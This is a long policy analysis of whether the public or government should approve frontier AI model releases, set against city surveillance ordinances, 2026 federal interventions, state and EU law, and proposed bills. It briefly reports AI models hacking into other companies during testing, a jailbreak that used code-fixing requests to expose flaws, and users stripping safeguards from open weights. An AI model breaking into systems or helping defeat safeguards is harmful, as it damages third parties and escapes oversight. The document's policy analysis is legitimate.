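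The think tank also claims the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. In its statement, Anthropic doesn't mention refusing any request, and describes weeks of joint testing before the launch. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court after a dispute over a defence contract, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove a motive.

It is uncertain whether the government could defend such a system in court. A different article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that judges would quickly block an attempt. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) cites research that raises significant doubts about whether the export rules were meant to cover AI models at all. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which brought Fable 5 back in under three weeks but left those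 doubts unresolved.

Critics with quite different politics agree that the process is irregular. Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House intervenes company by company without spelling out the rules.

The American arrangement still looks more like a veto than a licence, because a developer may release a model unless officials object. A licence, like a council's binding vote, would require approval first. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without any reported permission and lost the model afterwards. The release of GPT-5.6 came closer to licensing, particularly if Lutnick did tell Altman to wait for approval.

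Later releases don't settle who decides. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A phased rollout isn't by itself evidence of government pressure, because companies phased their launches for commercial and safety reasons long before any official asked them to.

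### The unpublished framework

The executive order was supposed to replace these improvised dealings with a regular process. On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The order does not require officials to publish the framework, and according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), they did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies.

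Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for the framework's release. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so smaller competitors had to guess at rules the big companies knew.

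The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it restricted sharing them with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one person's view.) The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

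There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since publishing the exact hacking tasks would let developers train for them and might teach attackers something. But that doesn't justify hiding how long a review may last, who can qualify as a trusted partner or how a company can appeal. San Francisco's auditors made a similar distinction when they suggested that the sheriff could publish a policy and keep sensitive details confidential.

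The Center for American Progress warns that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, without having to tell anyone. The think tank has no evidence that this has happened, but it argues that the current rules, as far as they are publicly known, would not prevent it.

The administration also influences who else may examine a model. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request matters because foreign testers are among the few outside checks on both the companies and the American government.

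### What California, New York and the EU require

California's and New York's frontier model laws are public, unlike the federal framework, but neither lets a regulator stop a release, as Just Security points out.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The law sets the threshold for these at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By the time the developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report on that model, including a summary of its risk assessment. It must also notify the state of serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that fails to publish these documents or makes false statements about the risks. A company could still be complying with SB 53 if it truthfully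 reported a serious danger and launched the model anyway.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also a disclosure law. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban might have let the state go to court over a dangerous launch, but the final law does not include it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document what they can do, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as large-scale harm to public safety. But according to Just Security, neither the Act nor its compliance guidance specifies how much reduction is enough, so developers largely judge that for themselves.

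The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. But Article 93 allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine one that refuses. The Act's timetable gave the Commission these powers from August 2026. They apply to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could stay on sale in the United States.

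| Authority | What the developer must do before release | Can the authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Nothing; testing is voluntary | No |
| White House | Nothing, according to its own official | Not formally, but it got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 for 13 days |
| Commerce Department | Nothing specific to AI models | It used export controls to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5; the legal basis is in doubt |
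| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish similar safety information | No |
| European Commission | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | It can call for withdrawal from the EU market, backed by fines |

Withdrawal works only for models that the developer hosts itself, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. None of these authorities could recall open weights.

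Release rules can also come too late. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents involving its own. Anthropic's models did this while the company was testing them, so a vote on general release would not have protected the victims of those incidents.

### What part has the public had?

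The officials who pressed OpenAI work for an elected president, which gives their influence some democratic basis. But voters can judge a president only on decisions they know about, and the tests are classified and the framework is unpublished. No public hearing preceded the decisions on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

AI companies have consulted the public several times, but about how their models should behave rather than whether to release them. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and called the method Collective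 Constitutional AI.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the staff's, and performed about as well at language and maths. Customers never used this research model, but in 2024 Anthropic added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

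In 2023 OpenAI also started a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of consulting the public. Its suggested questions included how far an assistant should adapt to an individual user and how it should discuss public figures. The grants mostly produced prototypes. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge sample answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document in some places where people disagreed with it, and rejected or postponed other changes.

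Meta's community forums involved more deliberation. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. As in South Korea's reactor panel, participants read balanced material, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. The questions included whether a chatbot may seem human and whether it may draw on a user's past conversations, and majorities accepted both if the company told users. Meta promised to take the results into account, but particular product features are hard to trace to them.

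The companies chose the questions, assumed the models would be released, and could ignore the answers. When Meta asked participants whether a chatbot may seem human, they had no way to answer that it shouldn't be released yet. This is the "legibility trap" that Pandey and Saxena described in city records. Consulting the public about a model's behaviour can improve the model, as Anthropic's consultation apparently did, but it gives the public no power over whether the company releases it.

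Governments have held citizen panels on AI policy in general. In 2024, for example, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss the role of AI in the European Union. No government appears to have asked a citizens' assembly or its voters whether a particular frontier model should be released.

Polls suggest that people want someone outside the companies to have the power to refuse a release. In a British survey published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 88% thought it important that government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. It is easy to agree with such statements in a survey, and respondents weren't asked to give up a product they already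 used. Both questions were also about what regulators should do, so the answers don't show whether people want to decide on releases themselves.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made the most prominent demand for public consent in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

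The Statement would require public consent before a developer builds the system, much earlier than any law described here. It would also put the burden on developers, because the ban would stay in place if the public was undecided or indifferent. But the signatories did not define buy-in or propose who should measure it. A poll that the institute published alongside the Statement found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should wait until it was provably safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5% wanted it as fast as possible. By those figures, the condition was clearly not met. A referendum or a vote in Congress might give a different answer, and South Korea's panel showed how much opinion can change after a month of study.

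The Statement has no legal force. Ruberry reported that less than a year after the Statement appeared, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which the company described as meaningfully approximating "artificial general intelligence". That is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the Statement's ban might not have covered the model.

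## Which lessons carry over to frontier models?

No legislature or electorate has voted on whether to release a frontier model, so the surveillance ordinances are the closest evidence of how such a vote would work. Most of the differences between a police camera and an AI model make public approval harder, but a few make it easier.

| Feature | City surveillance equipment | Frontier model | Public approval is |
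|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The council controls its own police | A private company owns the product | Harder |
| Object of the vote | Equipment with a stated place and purpose | A general-purpose system that changes after release | Harder |
| Pace | A contract can last five years | Ten to twelve weeks between major releases in summer 2026 | Harder |
| Number of proposals | More than 300 existing technologies in San Diego alone | Perhaps 30 major releases a year | Easier |
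| Use before the vote | Usually none, if the equipment is new | The developer may already be using it | Harder |
| Ending use later | Possible, though removing equipment takes time | Hours for a hosted model | Easier |
| | | Impossible for open weights | Harder |
| Evidence | Police reports and other cities' experience | Mostly the developer's tests, some of them secret | Harder |
| Reach | Mainly people in the city | People everywhere | Harder |

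### The legal power to refuse

A city council funds its police department and can tell it what not to buy. It could also block AI tools that other city departments want, but that would affect only what the city uses. To stop a private company from releasing a model to everyone else, a government needs the authority to regulate that company.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it hard for a federal agency to find that authority in an old law. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Mark (2025) concludes in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that licensing frontier models would need a new, explicit law. The paper's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes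 it as a starting point.

The June directive against Anthropic shows how an older law can be hard to apply to a frontier model. The export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce might reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners already excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can, with much work, reverse-engineer that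 too.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government, calling its legal theory plausible. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. A court might have settled the question after Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued over the directive on 23 June, but the company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

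Congress could supply the missing power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would do this and override state AI laws. A House draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier model laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Either bill would therefore move decisions about frontier models away from the state legislatures that have acted so far.

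A company is in one respect easier to control than a police department, because its owners bear the cost of a fine. When city police break their own use policy, taxpayers pay the damages, and the council has to discipline officers it relies on. The AI industry may also put up less opposition than the police departments that stopped ordinances in St. Louis and Miami Beach. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

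### The First Amendment problem

Even a clear statute could fail in court, because the First Amendment protects free speech and judges are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

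A licensing rule can also be a prior restraint. Maryland once required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing any film, a fairly pure form of pre-deployment approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the procedure. It held that censors must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly.

Whether these limits apply to a frontier model depends partly on whether the model counts as speech, which is unsettled. The answer may differ for the code engineers write, the weights training produces and the text users read.

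Federal appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment protects code. In a February 2026 case about files for printing guns, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive use. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to adopt the Sixth Circuit's rule, under which code that communicates ideas counts as speech and its function matters only when a court asks whether the restriction is justified. Mark thinks the programs engineers write to train a model are probably protected but the weights are not, since they are instructions to a machine that nobody reads as a message. An article in the legal publication Lawfare disagrees, arguing that models have a good claim to be pure speech, which would subject most restrictions on them to strict scrutiny, the hardest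 constitutional test.

TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* contends that most current proposals to regulate chatbot outputs would fail that test. The law professor Peter Salib replies that speech is protected only if the speaker is, so rules about AI outputs burden human speech only indirectly and should face a milder test. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call a model's output speech, and that the case then settled.

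Mark advises drafters to assume that models will get a high level of protection, and to write a law that could survive anyway. The paper's analysis implies that such a law should have these features:

- Congress grants the power explicitly and defines the standard for refusal.
- The tests target dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and never opinions.
- Officials have a short deadline, must justify a refusal, and can be overruled by a court.
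- The agency bases its criteria on evidence and applies them consistently, because judges strike down "arbitrary or capricious" rules.
- The law defines when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, since the government would then owe it a fair procedure before taking that interest away.

Judges have some precedent for accepting this. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark expects judges to find the risk of biological weapons more persuasive than the risk of humans losing control of AI, which may strike them as too abstract.

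These safeguards are hard to apply to a public vote. San Diego's councillors weigh benefits against costs without a set standard, so a judge has little to check, and a referendum produces no reasons. If a court applied the *Freedman* rules to models, it probably couldn't allow a binding vote in which a legislature blocks a release by doing nothing. Officials would have to refuse promptly and defend the refusal, which would make the binding vote closer to a veto. The law would be easier to defend in court if the public or its representatives voted on the standard and an agency applied it to each model.

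Administrative law creates a similar tension. Before a federal agency can issue a major rule, the White House may review the draft for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Mark urges Congress to exempt the agency from the White House reviews and notes that it could waive public comment too. Waiving comment would save a month or two but remove the public's one guaranteed chance to be heard.

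Developers may challenge even much milder laws. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) discusses xAI's free-speech challenge to a California disclosure law. That challenge had reached an appeals court by June. The First Amendment doesn't apply to governments outside the United States, so this part of the problem is largely American.

### What would the public be approving?

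San Diego's council knew how many streetlights would carry plate readers, roughly where they would go and what they would record. Some of that certainty was misplaced, because the police later stretched a phrase in their policy to cover internal investigations, but the devices still only read plates. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a fraud, and customers find uses its developer never thought of. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned in an article that government approval would create "a false sense of security" because a laboratory can only test so much of a general-purpose technology. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, reposted the article.

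The weights are also only part of the product. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra limits on what users can do. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on the market by retraining the classifier that screens for misuse. A vote on the weights alone would therefore have treated Fable 5, the public product, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, as identical. Approval would have to cover the weights, the safeguards and the terms of access.

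A use policy for such a package could limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted customers and set a minimum rate at which the safeguards must block known attacks. It could specify which tools the developer may connect, such as a web browser or a system for running code, and how long the developer must keep records of use. It could also require reports of serious incidents and list the changes that require a new vote, such as a large rise in a hacking score or the removal of a safeguard.

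It could not list the permitted uses the way a camera policy does, or reliably control the software that customers build around the model. Sometimes it couldn't even separate a permitted use from a forbidden one. The June jailbreak was just a request to fix flawed code, which is ordinary work for a programmer but also reveals the flaws to an attacker. Enforcing a rule that allowed defensive work and banned offensive work would have required knowing why the user asked.

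Frequent updates make it hard to decide which changes should trigger a vote. If every change needed one, the reviewers would spend most of their time on trivial changes, as San Francisco's did with people counters. If only major changes did, someone would have to decide what was major, and the developer would usually know first. Seattle's council could see how far its plate readers were expanding by counting police cars, but there is no equally obvious way to measure how much a model has changed.

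### Could a public review keep up?

San Diego's privacy board has up to 90 days to review a proposal before the council holds a hearing and votes. For comparison, these are the gaps between some major AI releases of 2026.

| First announcement | Next announcement | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, limited access, early April | Fable 5, general release, 9 June | About two months |
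| Fable 5, general release, 9 June | Fable 5.1, general release, 1 September | 84 days |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview, 26 June | GPT-6 Astra, first limited access, 3 September | 69 days |

The Anthropic dates come from *Behold Mythos!*, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The OpenAI dates come from Whitford's *OpenAI limits model release following latest US government intervention* (2026) and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

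All three gaps are shorter than the board's 90 days. If the board used its full time and the council then posted the papers for 21 days before a hearing, as the ACLU's model bill requires, the vote would come on day 111 at the earliest. If review of GPT-5.6 had started on 26 June, the council would have voted on 15 October, six weeks after GPT-6 Astra appeared. For Fable 5, the vote would have come on 28 September, nearly four weeks after Fable 5.1 appeared.

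In practice, a binding rule would hold back the newer models too, so they would queue for review. At these intervals, each developer would average 1.3 to 1.6 open reviews (111/84 and 111/69), and six developers would together have eight to ten. A well-staffed body could manage that many, though nine volunteers probably could not.

The more serious drawback is the delay itself, since each model would reach the public nearly four months late. Whether that delay is unacceptable depends on the model. Drug companies wait much longer, and AI developers already delay releases when they see a reason. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for extra safety tests after concluding that it might reach "Critical" on the company's cyber-risk scale. The release intervals also reflect competition and marketing, and a company that had to pass a review each time might release fewer, larger updates.

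Some of the review could happen while a model is in limited use, as Mythos Preview was for about two months. A public body that started then could use most of its 90 days without delaying the public release. But it would be studying an unfinished product. Anthropic's model, for example, still lacked the safeguards that later made a public version possible.

### Harm before the vote, and no second vote

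If a council refuses a new camera, the police can't use it, but if a frontier model is refused public release, the company's staff can still use it internally. In the article that Encode reposted, Helen Toner, the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that many of the most concerning risks come from internal use. Toner argued that barriers to release wouldn't reduce those risks and would lengthen the time that a company has an advanced model that the public and independent experts can't examine.

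The summer 2026 break-ins by models being tested support the first half of that argument. The second half is harder to judge, because a reviewing body could demand access for independent experts during its review. But a rule that covers only public release gives a cautious company a reason to keep a model in-house, where no vote is required.

Moving the vote earlier would cover internal use, but voters would have less evidence. Before training there is no model to test, and before internal deployment probably only the developer's own staff and people they invited will have tested it. A refusal would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see internal use the way residents can see a camera on a pole.

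Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a later vote can't undo the release. San Diego's council, by contrast, could change its mind about plate readers after it had three years of evidence. Users can also remove safeguards built into the weights and run the model without a classifier. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government's court order similarly became pointless the day another newspaper published similar information.

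A hosted model, by contrast, is easier to cancel than a city's system because there is no equipment to take down. Anthropic disabled its models within hours in June. It makes sense to approve a hosted model on weaker evidence than an open one, because a mistake can be corrected. The difficulty is political, since millions of people may rely on the model by then. A company that had won formal approval might also have a legal interest to defend, which San Diego's police did not.

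### Evidence that the public can't see

Councils depend on the applicant for information, because the police write the impact report. But a council can check that report against what happened in other cities, whereas a new frontier model has no record of use elsewhere to check against. The developer ran most of the tests, chose which ones to run, and decides how much access outside evaluators get.

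The dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard it could be for voters to judge whether a model is safe. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. In his account, as Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, while Anthropic said it exposed only minor flaws. Both sides had far more expertise than any council, yet they disagreed about a technical fact. Voters would have needed the details of the technique to decide who was right, and publishing those details would have given it to attackers.

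Police also argue for secrecy because disclosure can help criminals, but on a smaller scale. Revealing a camera's location helps a local car thief avoid it, whereas publishing a working jailbreak or a recipe for a pathogen helps attackers anywhere in the world. Some of the evidence about a frontier model therefore has to stay secret, so voters would partly have to trust whoever had seen it.

The government kept much more than that secret in June. The directive became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the directive cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also never specified which military use the models had made possible. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests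 that Commerce could have published the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other companies' models had the same weakness, all without revealing sensitive information. A council could hold a useful hearing on those facts, though it would still have to trust the tests without being able to check them.

### Whose vote counts?

Nearly everyone San Diego's cameras film lives there or chose to visit. A frontier model affects people around the world, most of whom could not take part in any one country's vote. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, one government's directive in June took its models away from users worldwide. A vote by the American public could have the same effect.

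A refusal also doesn't bind developers in other countries. If American voters turned down a model, a foreign company could release a similar one, and if its weights were open, Americans could download it. Austrian voters couldn't stop reactors across the border either, but nobody could copy those reactors into Austria overnight. National approval therefore restrains a capability only while the main developers are in countries that have agreed to restrain it, or while the refusing country is far enough ahead for its refusal to matter. Otherwise, a country that refuses alone bears all the disadvantages of going without the capability.

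### The case that the analogy fails

The ordinances had most of their effect through amended policies and, more rarely, later cancellation. An amended policy works if the technology stays roughly the same and officials can tell when someone breaks the rules. Cancellation works if the harm appears slowly and the city can remove the equipment. A frontier model can fail to meet all four conditions, because it changes within weeks, its misuse can look like ordinary work, the worst harm may come before release or in a single event, and open weights can't be taken back.

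The ordinances were also weak in much easier conditions. Councils had clear legal power over departments they funded, yet they approved almost everything, and police in San Francisco and Oakland broke the rules for years. A similar procedure seems unlikely to do better against some of the world's richest companies, whose products the Constitution may protect. It might even do harm if official approval made customers less careful or a slow process kept models in the laboratory longer.

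This argument is strong against having a legislature or the voters decide on each model as it reaches the public, but weaker against public control in general. Several of the failures it relies on, such as missed deadlines and missing audits, happened because the laws lacked penalties or enough staff, not because of frontier models.

### The case that it holds

One argument for the analogy is that reviewers would have few frontier models to assess. If six companies each released a major model every 69 to 84 days, reviewers would face about 26 to 32 decisions a year, whereas San Diego's council dealt with 54 police technologies in one month. With so few proposals and such high stakes, a government could afford to spend far more on reviewing each model than any city spends on reviewing a camera. It would also know whom to watch, because few organisations have the money and computing power to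 train a frontier model.

Disclosure has also led to action, even where the public lost the first vote. New York's council wrote some of its inspector general's recommendations into law, and San Diego's council removed the city's plate readers after an internal report became public. Officials could act without having foreseen the problem, but they needed a steady supply of information and a later chance to use it.

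Something similar has started to happen with AI. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the White House, which had avoided AI regulation for more than a year, began to consider government testing and issued an executive order in June. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July, within days of the news that an OpenAI agent had hacked a startup. The bill is not law, and the executive order left testing voluntary, but in both cases politicians moved faster than most city councils did.

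The public learned of the San Diego police's internal affairs searches about fifteen months after they happened. At the pace of summer 2026, a developer would release five or six more models in that time. San Diego's experience supports approving a hosted model provisionally and reviewing it as evidence arrives, but only if the evidence comes out within weeks. It doesn't offer the same support for approving open weights, since the city's second vote mattered only because the city could still turn the system off.

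## What would give public approval of frontier models real force?

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, several think tanks and members of Congress published plans for reviewing frontier models before release. The plans differ on whether a reviewer should be able to block a model, and none is known to give the public a vote. But some provide the testing, deadlines and emergency powers that public approval would need.

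### Who could stop a model?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the experts and equipment to do it. CAISI would test each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, so states could not add the power to block a release.

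OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", but its plan would give CAISI about as much power as a city privacy board and leave each release to the lab that developed the model.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published eight days later includes ways to stop a model. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it in public. A government agency could then act on any of four violations:

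- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests lawmakers might start with a lighter version.

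The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a leaked copy, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A missing evaluation would apparently no longer be enough. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, but the company agreed to revise it after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

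*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes a simpler rule that a developer can't release a model that fails its review. The reviewer could be CAISI or a private company that the government licenses. Decisions to block or release would expire after a set time and be reversible as far as possible.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before Congress by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

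Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would create a full licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace of summer 2026, each leading developer would release six to eight more major models in that time.

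| Proposal | Who tests | When the developer may release | Comparable council power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | After the evaluation, or once CAISI misses its deadline | Advice only |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Unless an agency or court intervenes over a listed violation | Veto |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | After the model passes | Binding vote |
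| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Veto |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | If the model meets federal standards and the Secretary does not block it | Veto, with standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | After approval | Binding vote |

The July version of FRONTIER set time limits on government action. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. These limits protect developers from indefinite suspensions,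 but the suspension of a dangerous model would also end if officials missed a deadline.

Under most of these plans, the public could only read safety frameworks, test results and audit reports, with secrets removed. FRONTIER would also let the public comment on the rules for verifiers and for developers' safety frameworks.

Yet the July version would have had private verifiers make a judgement that arguably belongs to the public. It defined acceptable safety as reducing risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Specialists can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority on how much benefit would justify a small chance of mass death. Oakland's elected council decides a similar question about cameras, whereas under FRONTIER a company paid by the developer would decide.

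### What happens when the reviewer is too busy

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) argues that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It would be weakest when the most models were waiting. Khan points out that this reverses the usual logic of precaution, because a product could be released on the grounds that the regulator was too busy.

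Sexton says CAISI is understaffed and has a budget of $15 million a year, but gives no headcount. If six companies released 26 to 32 major models a year between them, the budget would come to roughly $470,000 to $580,000 per model, assuming CAISI did nothing else. If an expert cost $400,000 a year with overheads, the whole budget would pay for 37 experts, with almost nothing left for computers. Sexton wants at least $100 million, or $3.1 million to $3.8 million per model. Khan expects salaries and secure facilities for classified work to be harder to pay for than the computing needed to run the tests.

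Suppose CAISI can finish 20 evaluations a year on time and developers submit 30 models. Under OpenAI's rule, ten models a year would reach the public without a finished evaluation, and developers would have a reason to submit when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. That would help during a temporary rush, but if CAISI fell ten models behind every year, the extensions would run out too. Congress would have to pay for more reviewers or let CAISI give minor updates a shorter check, much as San Jose sorts surveillance tools by risk.

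Khan also questions whether private verifiers are necessary. Governments usually license outside assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could probably start sooner, would have easier access to classified information, and would not depend on the developer for their pay. Sexton sees an advantage in private verifiers because they might be harder for the White House to pressure. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning them to developers at random, which would partly address the conflict of interest.

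### The case against requiring permission

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro opposes any requirement to get government permission. Castro wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, while the White House was still considering the June executive order.

Castro expects technical decisions to become political once a company needs permission to sell its product. In Anthropic's contract dispute with the Department of War, the department would have had far more leverage if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. Developers who needed approval would also divert effort from improving their models to pleasing officials.

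Castro also rejects the comparison with medicines. A drug acts directly on the body, whereas a model produces information, which makes it more like software or publishing, where American law rarely requires prior approval. Even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has led to years of disputes about delay and censorship.

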